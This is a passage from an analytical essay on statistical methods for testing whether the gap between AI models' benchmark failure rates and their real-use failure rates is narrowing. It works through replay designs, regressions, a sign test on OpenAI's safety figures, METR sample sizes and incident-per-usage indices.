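Repairing a benchmark can also change the trend. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose significantly across the models. If a company switched to the reduced task set between two measurements without rescoring its older model versions, its measured gap would widen because of the switch alone.

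Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that success rates could rise substantially as users learn to write better requests. When a request to fix a bug also described how the software should behave, four models' success rates rose by an average of 8 percentage points. Only about 5 percent of real requests included this information. If half of all users started adding it, the success rate on bug fixes would rise by about 4 points without any change to the model.

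Better requests and better filters help users, but they don't show that the model improved or that the next benchmark result will be a more reliable guide to performance in real use.

Changes in how often incidents are reported are hard to correct for afterward. Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in their statistical model of deepfake incidents to adjust for media attention. But people may also search more because there are more deepfakes, so the adjustment may remove part of the real trend. The researchers concluded that such models weren't enough to determine risk without expert judgment. A random sample of uses avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reporting.

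### Running old and new models on old and new traffic

A developer can separate most of these explanations by freezing the test and the grader, keeping the old model available, and saving a sample of old traffic. When a new version comes out, the developer runs both models on both sets of traffic. These are invented failure rates:

| | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 6% |
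| New model | 5% | 4% |

The failure rate fell by 4 percentage points, from 8 percent for the old model on old traffic to 4 percent for the new model on new traffic. The new model's failure rate is 3 points lower than the old model's on old traffic and 2 points lower on new traffic. The change of model therefore accounts for 2 to 3 of the 4 points, and easier requests account for the rest. If the only change were that users had learned to avoid failures, both models would do better on the new traffic, but the new model would be no better than the old one on either set.

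*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) divides the gap into contributions from separate assumptions and warns that the size of each contribution depends on the order in which researchers relax the assumptions. Because no single division is correct, reporting the range of each contribution across different orders is more honest than choosing one order.

OpenAI has produced the bottom row of such a table by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To complete the table, it would have to replay both sets with GPT-5.2. All four rates should come from the same simulated environment, since OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from differences between its simulation and ChatGPT. Replays can't show how users would have responded to a different model later in the conversation, so the developer still needs the failure rates from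 real use.

The test needs fresh hidden items in each period, written to the same specification as the frozen ones. The old and new models both have to answer them, because the fresh items may be harder. Suppose the old model fails on 10 percent of the frozen items and 15 percent of the fresh ones, while the new model fails on 4 and 12 percent. The fresh items are probably harder, since the old model does worse on them. But the new model's failure rate triples while the old one's rises by half, which suggests the new model had seen some of the frozen items in training.

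*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses a similar check. For some tasks, it compares how much AI agents lose on hidden cases with how much a fixed reference design loses. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents lost 0.107 more on the scoring scale than the best-known designs did. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. Without a reference, it would have been easy to mistake all of the agents' loss for overfitting to the visible cases.

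Each model should also attempt each item several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Across 15 models released over about two years, reliability, which includes consistency between runs and robustness to rewording, improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. This is a reason to expect failures in real use to persist as scores improve, but both reliability and accuracy were measured on benchmarks.

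### A regression for several versions

With more than two versions, a regression can combine the results:

log(field failure rate) = category constant + b × log(benchmark failure rate) + c × years + error

Each row of data is one kind of failure for one version. The category constant allows for some kinds of failure being much more common in use than their test results suggest, and the error term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

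If the coefficient c is negative, the gap is closing, because the same benchmark result goes with fewer failures in use than it did before. A value of −0.22 means about 20 percent fewer failures each year.

The coefficient b measures how much the field failure rate changes with the benchmark failure rate. If b is 1, halving the benchmark rate goes with halving the field rate. If b is 0.5, a fall from 10 to 2.5 percent on the benchmark only halves the field rate, say from 20 to 10 percent, so the ratio of the field rate to the benchmark rate grows from 2 to 4 even when c is zero. To test whether this ratio is shrinking, the analyst should therefore fix b at 1, which makes c the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio.

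If b isn't fixed, random error in the benchmark results pulls it towards zero, so the estimate of c includes some of the model's ordinary progress. When failures are rare, the count may be zero, which has no logarithm. A count regression can handle zeros in the field data because it works directly with the number of failures and the number of uses. Abraham and colleagues proposed this kind of model for incident counts.

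The number of rows can overstate the evidence for a trend. Twenty kinds of failure in four versions make 80 rows, but only four release dates. An unusual month of traffic or a quirk of one model can affect all 20 rows for a version, so the evidence is closer to four observations than to 80.

### A worked test with OpenAI's rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes enough data for a simple test. For each model, the table below divides the number of failures per 100,000 real replies by the percentage failure rate on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult test prompts. It covers the seven categories in which both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 failed on at least one of those prompts.

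| Failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Harassment | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Sexual content | 12.9 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.7 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.6 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Graphic violence | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the ratio rises in five categories and falls in two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45 percent of the time (two-sided sign test). For a six-to-one split, the figure would be 12.5 percent, so all seven categories would have to move the same way to meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

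The result also depends on the starting point and on which categories are omitted. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the ratio falls in five of the same seven categories. Those seven exclude extremism, which has no ratio because of zero test failures, and non-violent wrongdoing, where zero test failures make GPT-5.4's ratio infinite. Counting the infinite ratio as a rise gives six of eight, with a p-value of 0.29.

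Some rates come from very few failures. GPT-5's rate for sexual content involving minors is 2.4 per 100,000, or about five replies in a sample of 200,000. The sign test also gives the 4 percent fall for graphic violence the same weight as the sevenfold rise for hate. The categories aren't independent, because they share models and users.

Even with a larger sample, researchers would still have to decide whether to measure the gap as a ratio or in percentage points. Test rates are far higher than real-use rates, so the gap narrows as a ratio when the real-use rate divided by the test rate rises. In percentage points, the gap depends almost entirely on the test rate, because none of these real-use rates exceeds 0.12 percent. Measured in percentage points, the gap shrank in three categories and grew in four.

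For a deliberately difficult test, it seems more useful to ask whether the ratio is stable enough for forecasting. In this case it wasn't, since a developer who applied GPT-5's ratios to GPT-5.4's test results would have underestimated hateful replies by a factor of seven and overestimated help with violent wrongdoing by a factor of 3.6.

OpenAI recomputed GPT-5's test results after its graders changed, which addresses the possibility that the new graders caused the changes in results. But GPT-5's conversations come from August to November 2025 and GPT-5.4's from two weeks in March 2026, so differences in what people asked could explain some of the changes.

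### How much data METR's trend would need

METR compared automated tests with maintainers' decisions and estimated that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real trend at the 5 percent significance level if the trend is about 2.8 times its standard error, so a trend of 9.6 points requires a standard error of about 3.4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so METR would need (5.5 ÷ 3.4)², or about 2.6, times as many patches, which is about 760 instead of 296.

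More patches from the same five models wouldn't be enough to test whether the gap is closing, because METR's standard error doesn't account for differences between models. Dropping GPT-5 alone cut the estimated trend by more than half.

Suppose models typically fall 5 points above or below the true trend line. With the five model release dates in METR's data, which span about 15 months, this scatter alone gives the estimated slope a standard error of about 5 points a year. Reviewing more patches from the same models wouldn't reduce that error.

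If METR reviewed about as many patches per model as before, it would need about 35 models released over the same 15 months to detect the trend reliably. Ten models would be enough if their release dates were spread over 30 months, because a longer period makes a trend much easier to measure. The maintainers should review old and new patches together, without knowing which is which, in case their standards have changed.

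METR should also report the trend in the share of passing patches that maintainers reject, since the gap in percentage points can grow simply because models pass more tests.

### Comparing incidents with usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built indexes of incidents and usage for 2023 to 2025, generally by setting each data series to 1 in 2023 and averaging the series within each index.

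| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| OpenAI's figures on notices received, content moderation and child-safety reports | Gemini's monthly users |
| Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Text and other data processed by models, in tokens |
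| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without each series in turn, and this ratio always fell by between 69 and 89 percent. When they removed two series at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the other case, they removed the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, and the ratio rose sharply. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

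They acknowledge that the indices have only three yearly data points, that the usage data mostly cover consumers, and that the incident index is a "very noisy signal". They call their conclusion directional but not definitive.

The result suggests that usage has grown much faster than publicly visible incidents. It doesn't show whether systems fail less often, because much of the incident index doesn't count failures. The numbers of banned accounts and child-safety reports depend on how people misuse a product and how hard the company looks for misuse. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, which can arise even if a model answers every question correctly.

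Newer models can inflate the usage index because they often write long reasoning before they answer, so the number of tokens can multiply while people ask the same number of questions. Trout and colleagues point out this inflation and note that Google's figures include the AI in its search engine.

Removing one or two series shows whether the result depends on them, but can't correct an error that affects most of the series. Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported. An 80 percent fall in the probability that an incident is reported would be enough to produce their result.

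Only one of the comparisons takes both of its figures from the same company. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12 percent. The combined indices imply an average fall of about 56 percent a year. The OpenAI comparison has its own biases, since better detection raises the moderation figures, but it shows how much the estimated fall depends on what is counted.

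Even a perfectly measured incident rate couldn't show that the gap is closing, because the analysis has no benchmark results to compare it with. Suppose the field failure rate fell by 80 percent, from 10 to 2 percent, while the benchmark failure rate fell from 5 to 0.25 percent. Systems would be much safer to use, but the field rate would have gone from twice the benchmark rate to eight times the benchmark rate.

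### A rule to fix in advance

With so many scales, starting points and categories to choose from, an analyst can find almost any trend after seeing the data. The rule therefore has to be public before the results come in. For a benchmark that is meant to resemble real use, and a system that fails more often in use than on the benchmark, it could work like this:

1. Name the failures, the task mix, the grader and the versions to compare. Use the field failure rate divided by the benchmark failure rate as the main measure.
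2. Calculate how many versions are needed to detect the smallest change that would matter, allowing for differences between models as well as between individual outputs. Don't announce a trend before then.
3. Declare the gap **closing** if the entire 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly change in the ratio is below zero and the field failure rate has also fallen. The ratio must also fall when the models run on the same saved traffic and fresh hidden items.
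4. Declare it **widening** if the entire interval is above zero and the ratio also rises in those checks.
5. Otherwise, declare it **undetermined**.

Requiring the field failure rate to fall prevents a developer from narrowing the gap just by using a harder benchmark. It also removes the dispute about scales, because if the ratio and the field rate both fall, and the field rate is still higher than the benchmark failure rate, the gap has narrowed on all four measures in the first table. When the ratio rises, the gap may still be shrinking in percentage points, so a finding that the gap is widening should always name the scale.

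An "undetermined" result doesn't mean the gap has stayed the same. To claim that it has, the developer would have to set a margin in advance, such as 10 percent a year in either direction, and show that the entire interval lies within it.
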